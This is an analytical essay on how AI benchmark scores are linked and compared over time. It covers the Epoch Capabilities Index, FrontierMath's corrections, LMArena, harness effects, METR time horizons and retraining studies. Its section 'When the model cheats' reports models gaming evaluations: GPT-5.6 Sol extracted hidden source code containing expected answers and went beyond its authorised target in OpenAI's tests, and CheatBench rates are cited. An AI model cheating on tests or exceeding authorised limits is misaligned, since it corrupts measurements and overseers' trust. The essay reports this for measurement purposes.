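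The current index instead makes the difficulties of all the benchmarks add up to zero and sets the geometric mean of their slopes to 1. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Because those two scores are fixed, they have no margin of error, and the margin for any other model describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them.

Each update re-estimates all model scores and benchmark difficulties from the full data, so a model's overall score can change even when nobody has tested it again. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says these shifts may be slight. A new model's results on a benchmark can change the estimate of that benchmark's difficulty, which changes how an old model's result on it affects that model's overall score. Difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are the most likely to shift. Ho, Denain and colleagues think they have probably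 overestimated these difficulties, since few models had yet done well on the benchmarks.

Revising the estimate for either of the two anchor models changes every other model's ECI score. In the paper's units, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81, which is 0.84 below GPT-5. The 20 ECI points between them therefore cover 0.84 units, which puts GPT-4 at 125.0. If new data raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 1.86 and changed nothing else, 20 ECI points would cover only 0.79 units. GPT-4 would drop to 123.4, and the measured pace of progress would rise by 6%. As with rating lists, an analyst should therefore take all the scores in a comparison from one edition.

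### How well the index holds up

The index can be tested by whether it predicts something outside the benchmarks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates "time horizons", the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of METR's models and checked it on the other 40%. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. FrontierMath alone explained 97%, but on only about ten models, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few.

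The index is also fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks. The best models gained 0.55 units a year in the main analysis. When the researchers repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks, the median gain was 0.54 and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64.

They also looked for signs that developers tune models to particular tests. They fitted the index once on benchmarks that leading developers had publicly reported and once on benchmarks that none of them had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is about a fifth of a year's progress. This difference could easily be chance (the average p-value was 0.22). But reporting a score is a weak sign of having trained for the test, and 19 benchmarks may be too few to detect a real effect of that size.

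The larger weakness is the assumption that one number can describe a model. Epoch AI's *AI in math* notes that Claude models do better on software benchmarks and worse on mathematics benchmarks than their overall index values predict. The comparison uses a variant of the index, described in Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, that keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index but recalculates a model's capability from its scores in one field.

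Such specialisation can distort a link. If Claude models were the only ones to take both a coding test and a mathematics test, the mathematics test would be rated harder than it is for most models. Including people makes the distortion worse. According to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, most humans get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single scale therefore cannot rank the difficulty of these two tests correctly for both groups.

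People also disagree about what a distance on the scale means. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a gain of 10 points should be as impressive from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the intervals come from the modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. The paper's own tests partly support this objection. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fitted the scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, and the two shapes space the models differently, particularly where scores are near 0% or 100%.

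The order of the models and the large gaps between them are therefore more reliable than claims about changes of pace. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. When they ran the same method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still detected one 38% of the time. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to look further.

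Their method also uses average scores instead of answers to individual questions, because many benchmarks publish only averages. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight, and nobody can run the usual check on questions shared between tests. If a benchmark's questions leak, the index still uses the same difficulty for every model, so the newer models' advantage counts as capability.

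### FrontierMath before and after its correction

FrontierMath is a useful test case because many of its questions changed at once and the reason is known. Its problems come in Tiers 1–3 and a harder Tier 4. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The second version, released on 12 June, corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, so 42% had contained errors. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that models ranked similarly on the new version but all scored higher.

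Splicing the two versions together would be badly misleading. OpenAI had reported 51.7% on Tiers 1–3 for GPT-5.5 in April, according to *AI Benchmark Update* (2026). In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected tiers. That looks like a gain of 35 points in two months. But only 172 of the original 300 problems in those tiers were sound, or 57%. If no model received credit for a flawed problem, GPT-5.5 had already solved about 90% of the sound ones, and Fable 5 was not ahead of it at all. (This is the most favourable estimate for GPT-5.5, since a model could sometimes have matched a wrong answer.)

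Systems tested on both versions link the scores more directly. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's blog post that draws on secondary leaderboards, lists Tier 4 scores on both versions for two systems. GPT-5.5 rose from 35.4% to 72.5%, and Google's AI co-mathematician rose from 48% to 75.6%. The post attributes most of GPT-5.5's rise to the corrections.

We can check that claim using the number of problems. Tier 4 had 50 problems, two of them public, so 35.4% corresponds to 17 of the 48 private ones. About 30 of those were sound. Again assuming no credit for flawed problems, GPT-5.5 had solved about 57% of the sound ones, and it would have scored about the same on the new version if it had done equally well on the repaired problems. The corrections therefore explain perhaps 22 of the 37 points. Even solving all 12 repaired problems would have brought GPT-5.5 to only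 29 out of 41, or 71%. Different settings or a luckier run probably explain some of the remaining increase.

The same arithmetic predicts the co-mathematician's new score closely. Its 48% on the old version came from solving 23 problems, about 77% of the sound ones, and it scored 75.6% on the new version. But its first run had no compute limit, unlike the other models' runs, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

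An item response model would not have linked scores on the old and new versions well. On its scale, the co-mathematician's scores imply that Tier 4 became easier by 1.2 units. Reversing that shift for Fable 5's 88% predicts a score of 69% on the old version, but only about 63% of the private problems in that version were sound. Errors limit the highest possible score, and a change in difficulty can't represent that limit. It would be better to rescore the stored answers from the old runs on only the problems that Epoch AI left unchanged, 172 in Tiers 1–3 and 31 in Tier 4.

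### Rebuilding ImageNet

An earlier study replaced all the test images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and tested the same models on both sets. For most of the 2010s, researchers had judged image-recognition models by their accuracy on the same 50,000 test images. Because researchers had spent years choosing methods by their results on those images, the models might have become good at that test and not at recognising images generally.

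For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images, following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing programs on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the old images, but the programs ranked in almost the same order, and the gaps between them were usually wider.

That pattern counts against overfitting. If the newest programs had led because of repeated selection on the old images, they should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The item response formula predicts this pattern when a test gets harder. If the new test is 0.6 units harder for every program, one at 60% loses 15 points and falls to 45%, while one at 83% loses only 10 and falls to 73%.

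The images were harder because of how the researchers had selected them. Paid workers judged whether each photograph showed the given class, and the researchers matched the new images to the old ones by the share of workers who said yes. With only a few workers per image, that share is a noisy measure, so some ambiguous photographs got enough yes votes by chance to pass as clear ones. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Logan Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) estimated that this error explained most of the average drop of 11.7 points, leaving about 3.6 unexplained. So even a careful attempt to make an equivalent test produced one that was harder by several points, and the researchers noticed because they ran the same programs on both.

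### Three tests named ARC-AGI

The versions of ARC-AGI were never meant to be equivalent. Each puzzle in François Chollet's 2019 original shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently a player completes them compared with humans.

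A score of 50% means something different on each version of ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 both count solved puzzles, so models that have taken both can be used to link their scores. The link will be best for models that score well away from 0% and 100% on both. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to link because its score also depends on efficiency. A model that finishes every game with too many moves could score about the same as one that finishes half of them efficiently, and an item response model would assign them the same capability. Treating the three versions as one series would make every change of version look like a sharp drop in ability.

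### LMArena, a rating list with voters

LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has no fixed questions and is the closest thing in machine learning to a chess rating list. A user types any request and receives answers from two anonymous models. The user then picks the more helpful answer, and these votes determine the ratings (*Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). LMArena fits the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the same curve as Elo, to all the votes at once. A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

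Saturation is less of a problem for a rating list like LMArena's, because stronger models keep arriving as opponents. But LMArena's results depend on voters rather than fixed rules like those of chess, and both the voters and their requests change over the years. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns that developers can fit their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site. Models also disappear from the comparisons. Anyone can still run the chess program Rebel 6, but a language model that its company has withdrawn can no longer be compared directly with new ones. Its rating then depends on votes from earlier users, and is connected to current ratings only through models that remained available in between.

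LMArena also doesn't equalise compute, so its ratings combine the effects of better methods and more computation, as those on the KGS Go Server did. A model that takes a minute to answer competes against one that answers at once, and a developer can raise a model's rating by using more compute for each answer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises the Chatbot Arena leaderboard for letting a few companies, chiefly Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Choosing the best of several scores breaks the Bradley-Terry model's assumption of unbiased sampling. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points.

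LMArena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that it was not unfair if some developers chose to submit more models than others. It also rejected the simulation, arguing that a version users prefer deserves its higher score.

How serious the problem is depends on why the best version scored highest. After *n* votes at close to an even score, a rating has a standard error of about 347/√n points, or about 6 points after 3,000 votes. If ten versions were identical, the highest-scoring one would on average be rated only about 10 points too high (1.5 standard errors), and further votes would remove that advantage. For choosing the best of ten to add 100 points, the versions' scores must have a standard deviation of about 65. With 3,000 votes per version, a spread that large means that voters really do like some versions much better than others.

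LMArena is right that such a gain can be real, but it is a gain in pleasing LMArena's voters, and a company that can test ten versions is more likely to find it than a company that tests one. Anyone who uses the list to measure technical progress is therefore also measuring the effect of extra attempts at the test. A chess programmer would gain in the same way by entering ten builds of an engine and deleting the nine weakest from the list.

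## Comparing scores when graders, tools or thinking time change

Even when a benchmark's questions stay the same, a language model's score depends on how long it may work, which tools it has and how the tester grades its answers. Chess organisers such as CCRL set a time limit, a memory allowance and rules on opening books in advance, and the winner of a game is seldom in dispute. Benchmark organisers often leave one or more of these conditions unspecified, so two scores for the same model can differ by more than the scores of two successive models.

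### Thinking time

Inference compute is the counterpart of the chess time limit. Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every extra token takes computation. Users can often set a "reasoning effort" that changes how much of this the model writes. Testers can also use more compute by allowing several attempts or by supplying tools, such as a program that runs the model's code. Scores are hard to compare without this information, just as chess ratings are without the time control. In Hippke's experiments, the same copy of Stockfish 8 was rated 3302 or 1903 depending on how many nodes it could search.

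The effect of extra attempts is hard to correct for afterwards. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, it solves the task at least once in k tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Tries at the same task are not independent, so allowing several tries raises a model's score less than it would if they were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Counting a task as solved if any try succeeded would therefore raise the score from roughly 50% to about 67%. With six independent tries, each with a 50% chance of success, the score would be 98%. An analyst needs the results for each task to correct for the number of tries.

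Tokens are an imperfect unit, because a large model does more arithmetic per token than a small one, just as some chess engines do more at each node. Cost per task combines tokens, attempts and tools in one number, but prices change over the years for reasons unrelated to compute. The figure also depends on which costs are counted. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. The energy their brains used would have cost about 0.07 cents if bought as electricity.

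A curve of score against cost is more useful than a single score. It lets a reader compare two models at equal spending, or see how much each must spend to reach the same score, which gives something close to a compute-equivalent gain in dollars. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* has the data for one such curve. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its interactive games at six levels of reasoning effort, with two different harnesses:

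| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Cost | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the Standard harness, the effort setting with the best score also cost the least. A line through these points therefore slopes the opposite way from the chess results, where more search took more computation and won more games. A likely reason is that the effort setting controls how much the model thinks before each action but not how many actions it takes. A model that thinks too little may make more mistakes and need more actions, each of which adds to the cost.

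A chess clock, by contrast, limits total thinking time. To get the same kind of curve for Astra, a tester would stop each run after $5,000, $10,000 and $20,000 and record the score at each point. The tester could also calculate these scores afterwards from complete logs, provided the model had not known its budget and planned around it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* joins one model's reasoning levels into a line and lists entries from its Kaggle competition separately. Those entries run under strict compute limits, which are closer to CCRL's time controls than reasoning levels are.

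### The harness

Astra's two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from the same model on the same day. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Going from no effort to maximum added 27.5 points in the Standard harness but only 1.9 in the Provider Adapter, so the share of the total gain credited to each cause depends heavily on which is counted first, as with the SAT solvers.

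Most of that disagreement comes from the ceiling at 100%. On the item response scale used for linking tests, the extra effort is worth about 1.1 units in one harness and 0.9 in the other, while the change of harness is worth 3.7 to 4.0 units at either level of effort. The two effects then nearly add up. (The formula fits only loosely here, since ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success, and the odd result at low effort breaks the pattern.)

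Comparisons between models can mislead when their scores come from different harnesses. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread after Astra's launch set its 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled Sol's scores. If the same tripling applied to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23%. Astra would still be far ahead, but the two settings would have taken Sol about a sixth of the way from 7.8% to 100%.

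Chess organisers face the same choice with opening books. The Standard harness gives every model the same setup, as CCRL does for engines, and ARC Prize uses it to compare models from different companies. The Provider Adapter is closer to SSDF's practice of letting programs use their own books, and measures what a customer could achieve with the model and the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results, clearly labelled. It also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where the model could run code and wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize's human testers had no such tools, so it treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

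Improving a harness can be a form of algorithmic progress. When Astra solved a game at the same effort in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens overall with the Provider Adapter and took less than a third of the time. It achieved the same result with less compute, though the improvement came from the software around the model and not from its training. Ho and colleagues exclude such improvements from their estimate for language models, so a series that includes them measures a broader kind of progress.

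Recomputing scores from logs cannot remove the effect of the harness. A model's hundredth move depends on what its memory holds from the first ninety-nine, and a log from one harness doesn't show what the model would have done with a different memory.

### The grader

SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro use automated tests to check whether a model has repaired faults in real software. OpenAI audited both in 2026 and found tests that reject correct answers. A test might require a function name that wasn't in the task.

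Such errors shrink progress as well as lowering scores. If a model gets a share *a* of the answers right, the grader wrongly rejects a share *f* of right answers and wrongly accepts a share *g* of wrong ones, then

reported score = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

The measured improvement is therefore the true improvement in *a* multiplied by (1 − *f* − *g*). With *f* at 20% and *g* at 5%, a model that improves from 40% to 80% appears to improve from 35% to 65%, a gain of 30 points instead of 40. The formula assumes that the grader errs at the same rates with every model. However, a model that has seen the expected repair, including its function name, will lose fewer points than one that works out its own.

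Organisers can also change what counts as success. OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, gives very different figures for partial and full completion. Suppose every task requires ten correct steps and a model gets each right 90% of the time, independently. It completes 90% of the steps but only 35% of the tasks. If its reliability rises to 95%, it completes 95% of the steps and 60% of the tasks. The same improvement adds 5 percentage points to the partial score and 25 to the full-completion score.

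A tester who has kept the answers can easily undo both kinds of grading change. They can run the corrected tests on old repairs, and calculate either the partial or the full score from a record of each completed step. The published averages alone are not enough, because a model that completed 90% of steps could have finished nine tasks in ten and never started the tenth, or failed at the last step of every task.

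### METR's changing tasks

METR's time horizons have been through nearly all of these changes. METR estimates how long people take over each task, lets a model attempt it several times, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. METR (2026) gives the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is an item response model in which human time sets the difficulty of each task in advance.

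In January 2026 METR (2026) introduced version 1.1 of the test. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, which took the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those and estimated the rest. The new version narrowed the uncertainty for strong models. It also moved their horizons up and those of older models down:

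| Model | Old version, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

Between the first GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, the time horizon grew 26-fold on the old version of METR's test, doubling every 6.2 months, and 61-fold on the new version, doubling every 4.9 months. The doubling time in METR's own trend line, fitted to all the models since 2023, fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

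An analyst could undo part of this by refitting every horizon on only the tasks that are the same in both versions. By subtraction, there are 102 such tasks, and METR has published its data for both versions. But at most 14 of these tasks are eight hours or longer, which leaves few for measuring the strongest models.

METR changed its testing software at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. To find out how much that mattered, it ran some models on both. For three of them it used both sets of tasks as well, which makes a complete crossed comparison, in minutes:

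| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new software lowered the horizon by 17% on the old tasks and raised it by 3% on the new ones. Changing to the new tasks raised it by 23% under the old software and 53% under the new. The intervals are wide (39 to 150 minutes for the 78-minute estimate), but the results support METR's conclusion that the tasks and chance mattered more than the software. The software still had some effect on particular models, since GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old tasks under Vivaria, the old software.

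### The same runs, analysed differently

In March 2026, about five weeks after releasing version 1.1, METR corrected a statistical mistake. The fitting procedure had included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less.

The slope β matters so much because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. If a model succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks, the formula puts its horizon at 7.3 hours when β is 1 and 12.1 hours when β is 0.8. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, but the estimate fell to 9 when METR recalculated it as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Removing those stray failures lowered the horizon because the curve could then drop more steeply.

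Other reasonable choices moved Opus 4.6's horizon by similar amounts. Using different curves lowered it by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks lowered it by 40%, largely because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. All these estimates fall within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

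The human times are uncertain as well. METR estimates that a single person's time is within a factor of three of the true length for 80% of attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November, found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because doubling the length of every task doubles every horizon and leaves their ratios unchanged. But an error that grows with task length would change the trend, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people.

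Even when the doubling time is stable, some doublings of the time horizon can represent more improvement than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated from the data how task difficulty rises with the time humans need, and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through much of the 2-to-30-minute range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of the growth in those years required relatively little improvement.

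All of these revisions need only the stored results, so anyone with the data can apply one statistical model to every AI model and get a consistent series. This is much better than comparing a horizon published in February 2026 with one published in April.

### When the model cheats

METR's treatment of cheating affected its results far more than its statistical methods did. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

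| Treatment of cheating attempts | Sol's 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every 131 days, this gap equals about 20 months of progress. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its current tests are unreliable above 16 hours. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

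All three figures come from the same runs, but none of them shows whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly. The usual rule of counting the attempts as failures requires assuming that it could not, while counting them as successes requires assuming that it could. Discarding them requires neither assumption, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Only new runs that prevent the cheating could settle the question.

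The rule for scoring cheating also affects some models much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a Center for AI Safety test in which the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Successive models from one company can differ as much. OpenAI says that in its own test with difficult or impossible tasks, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, while Astra never did. If a tester counts cheating as failure, a later model that cheats less can score higher without being any better at the work.

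METR changed its tests again in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models design new evaluations and METR's staff judge them. The staff found none of the designs useful, yet METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year before. Human judges' standards may shift as they see better work, a problem that automated tests had avoided. Mixing old designs with new ones, without labeling them for the judges, would reveal such a shift.

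### Repairing a broken series

Regrading stored answers is the strongest repair because only the marks change. It suits corrected tests, new rules for partial credit and statistical fixes like METR's. It fails when the tester has kept only the totals, or when the new rule, such as allowing twice the time or warning the model not to cheat, would have changed how the model behaved.

For changes of that kind, testers can rerun the old models under the new rules, but they need working copies. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for version 1.1. Some were no longer publicly available, and others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that connects them to their tools. METR ran one version of GPT-4 and o1-preview on the new tasks before their developer withdrew them, though only with the old software. Reruns are also slow and expensive. A METR evaluation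 takes at least one or two weeks, and ARC Prize's twelve results for Astra cost about $359,000 in total. An old model may also do badly in a harness that suits newer ones, much as an old chess engine can make poor use of a very large search.

Testers can avoid rerunning every model by using a bridge sample. They run a few models under both sets of rules and use the average change to adjust the other models' scores. METR's five-model comparison of Vivaria and Inspect on the old tasks shows how this can fail. Inspect, the new software, lowered time horizons by about 6% on average, but GPT-4o's fell by 35% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 34%, so the average would have been a poor correction for either. Much of that spread is probably chance, which more runs would reduce, but they would not remove any real differences between models.

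Adjusting scores statistically without new runs is the weakest way to make them comparable, because it requires assuming how the models that weren't rerun would have scored. METR's long-term trend combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new ones for later models, and gives the same doubling time as before, 196 days. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the estimated time horizons of both GPT-4 versions fell by at least a third on the new tasks, and nobody has measured how much, if at all, those of the three earlier models would have fallen.

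## Retraining old and new methods with the same compute

Retraining a language model with more or less compute is the equivalent of running a chess engine on a faster or slower machine. Researchers train models with an old method and a new one at several levels of compute, then compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same performance. This gives the compute-equivalent gain. Retraining also avoids the problem posed by pretrained networks like those of Stockfish and KataGo, because the experimenters decide how much training compute each method gets.

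### AlexNet's accuracy for less compute

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, ran an early version of this test on image recognition. Their reference was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their copy of it had the right class among its five best guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet's test images. They measured how much compute newer networks needed to reach the same accuracy, using

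training compute = operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

where an epoch is one pass through the training images. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

| Network | Reduction in epochs | Reduction in operations per epoch | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet (2017) | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
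| ShuffleNet (2017) | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| EfficientNet (2019) | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet needed far fewer epochs than AlexNet but used 2.6 times as many operations per epoch. Most of ShuffleNet's gain came from using fewer operations per epoch. Counting epochs alone would have ranked GoogLeNet well above ShuffleNet, although GoogLeNet needed about five times as much compute.

The figure of 44 also depends on incidental training choices. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but reached 78.8% accuracy after 62, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30. The newer networks were sensitive to the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes after each batch of examples. Under the original schedule, many of them passed AlexNet's accuracy at epoch 31, when the learning rate dropped tenfold. Smoothing the schedule often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully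 changing final accuracy.

This comparison corresponds to Christiano's match at the old level of play, so it could miss gains that appear only at higher accuracy. Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, the 92.9% accuracy of the ResNet-50 network, and found a tenfold gain in about four years, a similar pace. (The table that OpenAI published with the results lists compute of 17 and 0.75 units for that pair. Their ratio is 23, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong.)

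Neither target measures what AlexNet itself contributed. No earlier system had reached its accuracy, and nobody knows how much compute an older method would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown suspect that such first-time achievements can represent efficiency gains of a factor of 100 or more, which would make the factor of 44 a serious underestimate of progress in the field.

### Removing one improvement at a time

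Ho and colleagues had estimated from published results that training language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues used retraining to find out which inventions were responsible. Much of their work compares LSTMs with transformers. An LSTM, a leading design before 2017, processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, can access the earlier tokens in its input directly.

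The team began with ablations, in which they replaced one modern component of a model with an older one, retrained the model and measured how much more compute it needed for the same result. The model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It had to reach a loss of 5.3, where loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token.

Most of the gains were small. Rotary encoding, a newer way of representing each token's position in the text, gave a factor of 1.44. A newer activation function, the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, gave 1.17. Changing the learning-rate schedule gave less than 1.05. The largest gain, 1.87, came from rescaling the numbers before each layer of the network instead of after it. AdamW, a newer optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters during training), gave the next largest, 1.67 in the revised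 version of the paper.

Estimates can differ even for a single component. For rotary encoding, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found a gain of about 1.7, while Biderman and colleagues (2021) found 1.1 to 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues noticed that papers introducing an improvement tend to report much larger gains than later papers that test it against others. One likely reason is that inventors tune their own method more carefully than the one they compare it with.

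Multiplying the separate gains also overstates the combined gain. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer with four components put back to roughly their 2017 form. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T because the parts around it don't fit. Ablations can exaggerate each component's contribution in the same way. How much they exaggerate is less certain, because the 1.33 comes from lines fitted through many training runs, and a comparison of individual runs gave 2.7.

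### Training at several sizes

Gains this small could not explain a factor of 22,000, so the team tested whether the gains grew with compute. It trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs over a similar range, all on the same collection of web text. For each design, it searched for the best learning rate at several sizes and used the trend to set the rate for the other sizes.

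Some of a model's loss is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The team put that part at 1.9 and fitted a curve to the rest, which I will call the excess loss in the formulas below:

| Design | Excess loss after training with compute C |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 × C^(−0.067) |
| Retro transformer | 74.9 × C^(−0.089) |
| Modern transformer | 86.2 × C^(−0.093) |

The exponents matter most, because they determine how quickly each design improves with compute. Suppose an old method has an excess loss of A·C^(−a) and a new one has B·C^(−b). If the new method trains with compute C, the old one needs some larger amount C′ to match it:

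A·C′^(−a) = B·C^(−b)

C′ = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a)

Dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

gain = (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows without limit. With b/a at 1.2, for example, it grows by 10^0.2, or 1.58-fold, for every tenfold increase in compute, and almost 16-fold over six such increases. (C here is the new method's compute. In terms of the old method's compute, as in the earlier definition, the same gain grows 1.47-fold per tenfold increase.)

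For the LSTM and the modern transformer, b/a is about 1.39, so the gain grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute:

| Transformer's training compute | Gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ operations | 6 |
| 10¹⁶ | 15 |
| 10¹⁷ | 37 |
| 10²² | about 3,200 |

The retro and modern transformers have nearly the same exponent, and the gain from retro to modern grows only about 1.1-fold with each tenfold increase in scale. The later improvements, at least as a group, therefore look almost independent of scale, unlike the move from LSTMs to transformers.

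The transformer's advantage grows more than 200-fold between 10¹⁶ and 10²² operations, so by Christiano's measure from chess it includes a very large amount of adaptation. As with the two chess searches, though, the growth comes from a single unchanged design, not from tuning for larger machines.

### Dividing compute between parameters and data

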